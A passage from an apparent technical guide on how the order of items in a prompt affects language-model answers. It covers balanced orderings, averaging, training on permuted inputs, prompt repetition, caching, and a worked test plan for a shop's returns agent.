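Rotation takes fewer calls than trying every order. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each item in each position once, so a preference for the first position helps every item equally. But A comes directly before B in three of the four orders, and B never comes directly before A. If B looks better right after A, it keeps that advantage in the vote. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also take four calls and balance positions, and each item comes directly before each other item exactly once. They still cover only four of the 24 possible orders.

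Liu and colleagues compared several methods on their decision model. They tested each question in as many orders as it had options, so that each option appeared once in every position. The loss in the table is average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every tested order.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1× |
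| Correcting for favored positions | 67.9 | 12.5 | 1× |
| Training on permuted orders, two passes | 68.6 | 9.8 | 1× |
| Averaging 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 | 2× |
| Averaging 4 random orders | 68.5 | 5.0 | 4× |
| Averaging 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlisting options, then averaging rotations | 68.5 | 0 | 14–32× |
| Tree attention, added without training | 66.8 | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention, with training | 67.9 | 0 | 1× |

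Averaging makes favorable and unfavorable orders partly cancel out, but it doesn't change how the model handles order. Each doubling of the computation brings a smaller improvement. On questions with ten options, averaging all ten rotations left a loss of 8.7 points, while averaging eight random orders left 7.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotation did worse because it mostly preserves the relative order of the options.

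The correction for favored positions estimates how much the model favors each position in general and adjusts for it. It did not help here, probably because the correct answers were already balanced across positions in the training data. It might work better on a model that strongly favors one position.

A developer could also sort the items, for example alphabetically, before building the prompt. The same items then always appear in the same order, so the loss is zero, and this takes only one model call. But sorting doesn't remove the position bias, so the answers can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a product that changes its name from "Zip bag" to "Bag" may move to the front of the list and gain an advantage.

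Averaging suits tasks with short answers, such as labels or yes/no decisions. A developer can't average five summaries, and a vote helps little if all five differ.

### Training on permuted inputs

Training a model on the same inputs in many orders teaches it that position doesn't predict the answer. This can weaken a learned position bias, but it doesn't guarantee the same output for every order, because the causal mask and position encodings remain.

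Permuting training data helps more than the table shows. When Liu and colleagues made four passes through the data in an unchanged order, the loss rose to 14.2 points. When they used a new order for each of the four passes, the loss was 9.5 points, about a third lower with the same amount of training. However, the extra passes reduced average accuracy on tasks unlike the training data, from 59.5% with one pass to 57.1% with four permuted passes.

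Another approach is to penalize disagreement between orders. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) applies this to models that score several documents in one prompt. Five trained scorers had almost the same ranking quality, but after a reordering, the sets of documents they kept overlapped by only 66% to 84%. The penalty made these decisions more stable without lowering ranking quality. The researchers also tried changing the prompt, but none of their changes solved the problem.

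Training might make a model invariant to order by teaching it to restore its input to a standard order internally. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a transformer with a causal mask and only attention layers can't do this, even when the input includes the permutation to undo. The same transformer can do it without the mask. The theorem doesn't show that training must fail, because real models also have feed-forward layers and there are other ways to become invariant.

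Training can also target habits that cause trouble in conversations, as *Found in Conversation* did by teaching models to wait for missing details.

### Repeating the prompt and reasoning before the answer

When a prompt is repeated, the model can process the early text in the second copy with the whole first copy as context. Leviathan and colleagues tested repetition on seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. When the models did not write out their reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. At the significance threshold they used, about seven differences would appear significant by chance, so most of the gains are real.

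Repeating the prompt produced the largest gains on an artificial task, in which the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. The request came after the list, so on the first reading nothing before the names indicated that their positions mattered.

Repeating the prompt doubles the number of input tokens but didn't lengthen the replies. Response times rose only for Anthropic's models on very long prompts. Both copies present the content in the same order, so repetition doesn't make a model invariant to order, and a preference for the first option can remain.

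Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating just the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading questions. When the question follows the passage, the model already processes it with the passage in context, so a second copy adds little. In Ok and Lee's experiments, repeating the answer options after the passage did help, because the first copy came before the passage.

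Written reasoning addresses the same cause as repetition and often begins by restating the request. This probably explains why repetition adds little when a model already reasons. Leviathan and colleagues tested repetition with step-by-step reasoning and found 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 cases without a clear difference. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repetition raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score by 3.09 points with prompts that required a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts.

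Reasoning takes far more time than repetition, because the model generates the extra text one token at a time. It may also add variation between runs, which would explain why it barely reduced Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate in Hanna and Feng's test.

Asking a model to be careful is much less effective. In the test with lists of 2,000 short texts, Chen and colleagues reminded three models to consider every item and suggested counting in groups and adding up the results. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was still 43 to 74 points under every prompt they tried.

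### Prompt caching and the best order

Prompt caching lets commercial services reuse work from an earlier call if the new prompt starts with the same text. It depends on the causal mask, which keeps a token's representation valid as long as nothing before it changes. Developer guides from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore recommend putting stable text at the start of the prompt and text that varies at the end.

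Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens of rules, a 6,000-token manual and a 50-token question. If the question comes last, the service can reuse 8,000 tokens and has to process only 50. If the question comes between the rules and the manual, it can reuse only the 2,000 tokens of rules and has to process 6,050.

Caching favors putting the passage before the question, which is also the order in which models usually answer better. The two conflict when a model does better with the question first, as GPT-5 mini did for targets near the end of a long transcript. Caching also makes permutation tests more expensive, because changing the order of the manual's chapters invalidates the cache for everything after the first change. When a developer repeats a prompt, the second copy of the manual follows the new question, so the service can't reuse the cache for that copy.

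### Testing one prompt

A deployer can combine these methods in, for example, a shop's returns agent. The agent's prompt contains rules, steps, four passages from the shop's policies and a customer's message. The deployer starts by marking which parts depend on which others.

| Part of the prompt | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| "Stay under 120 words"; "Use a polite tone" | A set |
| "Reply in the customer's language"; "Reply in English if you suspect fraud" | A possible conflict that needs a stated priority |
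| Look up the order, check that it is under 30 days old, issue the refund | A sequence |
| Four policy passages | A set, if none of them updates another |
| Customer's message | Fixed, at the end |

The language rules conflict when the shop suspects a Spanish-speaking customer of fraud. The deployer can add, "If you suspect fraud, the English rule overrides the customer's language."

Next, the deployer collects 500 past messages with known correct decisions and runs each message once with the passages in each of the four balanced orders, ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. The deployer also runs each message four times in a single order. Suppose the decision changes for 14% of messages across the four orders and for 6% across the identical runs, so the excess flip rate is 8 percentage points.

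Suppose also that accuracy in the four orders is 88%, 87%, 90% and 83%. The report should give both the mean, 87%, and the worst, 83%. It should also give the share of messages that the agent decides correctly in every order, perhaps 80%, and the share that it decides correctly in all of the identical runs, perhaps 85%. With 500 messages, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order that scored 83% is probably worse than the one that scored 90%. The deployer should still test the chosen order on new messages, because the best score among several orders is usually partly due to luck.

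The deployer can then keep the template fixed, including a rule for sorting the passages, and save the test with it. The deployer needs to rerun the test before using a new model, because an order that works well for one model can work poorly for another. A change to the search software also requires rerunning the test, since it can alter which passages the model receives and how long they are.

The refund steps need a different safeguard, because even a rare mistake costs money. The refund tool should look up the order, calculate its age itself, and return an error instead of paying if the order is too old. This prevents a late refund even if the agent skips the date check.
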